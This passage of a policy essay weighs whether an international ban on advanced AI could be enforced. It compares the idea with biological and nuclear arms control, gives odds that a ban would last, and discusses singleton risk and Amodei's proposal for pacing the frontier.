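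The ban on biological weapons worked much worse. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It could do so because the treaty had no inspections and a germ laboratory is easy to disguise. A ban on AI would partly resemble both cases. The largest data centres are as hard to hide as missile bases, but an algorithm is even easier to hide than a germ. The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI computing capacity, so an agreement between these two rivals could cover most of it.

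Better algorithms would also make the ban harder to enforce. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and researchers cut that number to a third every year. It would need about 400 chips after five years and only five after nine. Inspectors who started with a few hundred data centres would eventually have to check office basements. To prevent that, the ban would have to cover research into more efficient algorithms, which means policing what scientists study and publish. Yudkowsky and Soares already expect inspectors to look for small clusters, since their limit is eight chips.

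Other countries would also have less choice than the two main powers, since Yudkowsky wants the United States and China to back the treaty with the threat of bombing. The two would still be rivals, but to a country that had not signed, they would be much like a single ruler, at least on this subject. So rival states could probably enforce a ban at first, but the arrangement would look more like a singleton the longer it lasted.

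The ban would also have to work better than nuclear arms control has. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which joined the non-proliferation treaty, left it and tested a bomb. The world has survived that. If one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, it might not survive even one successful cheat. The table shows how likely a ban is to last if it has the same chance of failing every year:

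| Chance of failure each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

These figures are a serious problem for a permanent ban, but less so for one meant to last until somebody solves alignment. If that takes 20 years, even a ban with a 3 per cent annual chance of failure is more likely than not to last long enough. MIRI's plan therefore depends on how long it takes to produce more intelligent people, as well as on how well governments can inspect computers.

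### Would a pause help a singleton?

A ban could produce the singleton that Miller fears in at least two ways. One is cheating. When everybody develops AI openly, the leaders are weeks or months apart. If one project continues in secret after the others stop, its lead grows for as long as nobody notices. With capability doubling every four months, the secret project would be eight times as capable as the others after a year and 64 times after two. It would probably progress much more slowly than that, because it would have fewer chips and people, but its lead would still grow while the others were stopped.

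The other way is through the enforcers. A body that monitors the world's chips might use some of them for research, or its most powerful members might exempt their own military projects. When the ban ended, the people who had run it could be the only ones ready to build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky has a strong reply if he is right about alignment. Anyone who breaks the ban by building a superintelligence that nobody can control will die with everyone else. No government that understood this would want to cheat, and a ban between such governments would be easier to keep than most arms treaties. But if governments think they can control the AI, each has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. A ban is therefore less stable, and Miller's worry more serious, the less governments accept Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

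Miller doesn't have to show that anyone can build a perfectly aligned AI, because decentralists always held that institutions and rivals could restrain agents with imperfect goals. But the balance of power has to last, and the table applies to it too. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that one company or government breaks away from the others, the balance has only about a one-in-five chance of lasting 50 years. The ban has to last until people learn to build a safe AI, but a balance between competing AI projects has to last for as long as any of them could take over.

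Competition also makes the balance harder to keep. Each company has a reason to automate its research before the others do, and that automation could turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one. A government could also take over several competing companies at once. Competition may therefore only delay the concentration of power. The delay would still be useful if people used it to make computers secure and strengthen the institutions meant to provide restraint, but companies in a race have little time for that.

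### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something between a ban and a race in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, posted "Dario is right". The proposal was a notable change of emphasis for Amodei, since the podcaster Liron Shapira had discussed an earlier essay of his under the heading "Why Is Dario Dismissing an AI Pause?"

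The proposal could partly address both men's concerns. If all the leaders slow down equally, none gets further ahead, which should reassure Miller. Researchers would also get more time to work on alignment, though far less than Yudkowsky thinks they need. Evaluators who work inside a company would see problems that an investigator invited for six days might miss, but they could restrain the company only if they had the authority to stop something.

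The companies can't do this alone for long. If the leaders halve their pace, a developer four months behind them that continues at full speed will catch up in eight months. The leaders would then have to speed up again, persuade the newcomer to join them, or ask governments to slow it down. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break laws against collusion, unless a government permits the agreement. The second step therefore can't last without Amodei's third, which brings back the problem of enforcement. The problem would be milder, because a country that secretly continued at full speed would be gaining on rivals that were still advancing.
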